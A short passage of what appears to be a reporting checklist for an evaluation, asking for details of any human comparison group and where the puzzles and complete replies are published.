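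- for any comparison with people, who they were, what instructions and practice they had, and whether they could reread the text
- where to find the puzzles and the complete replies
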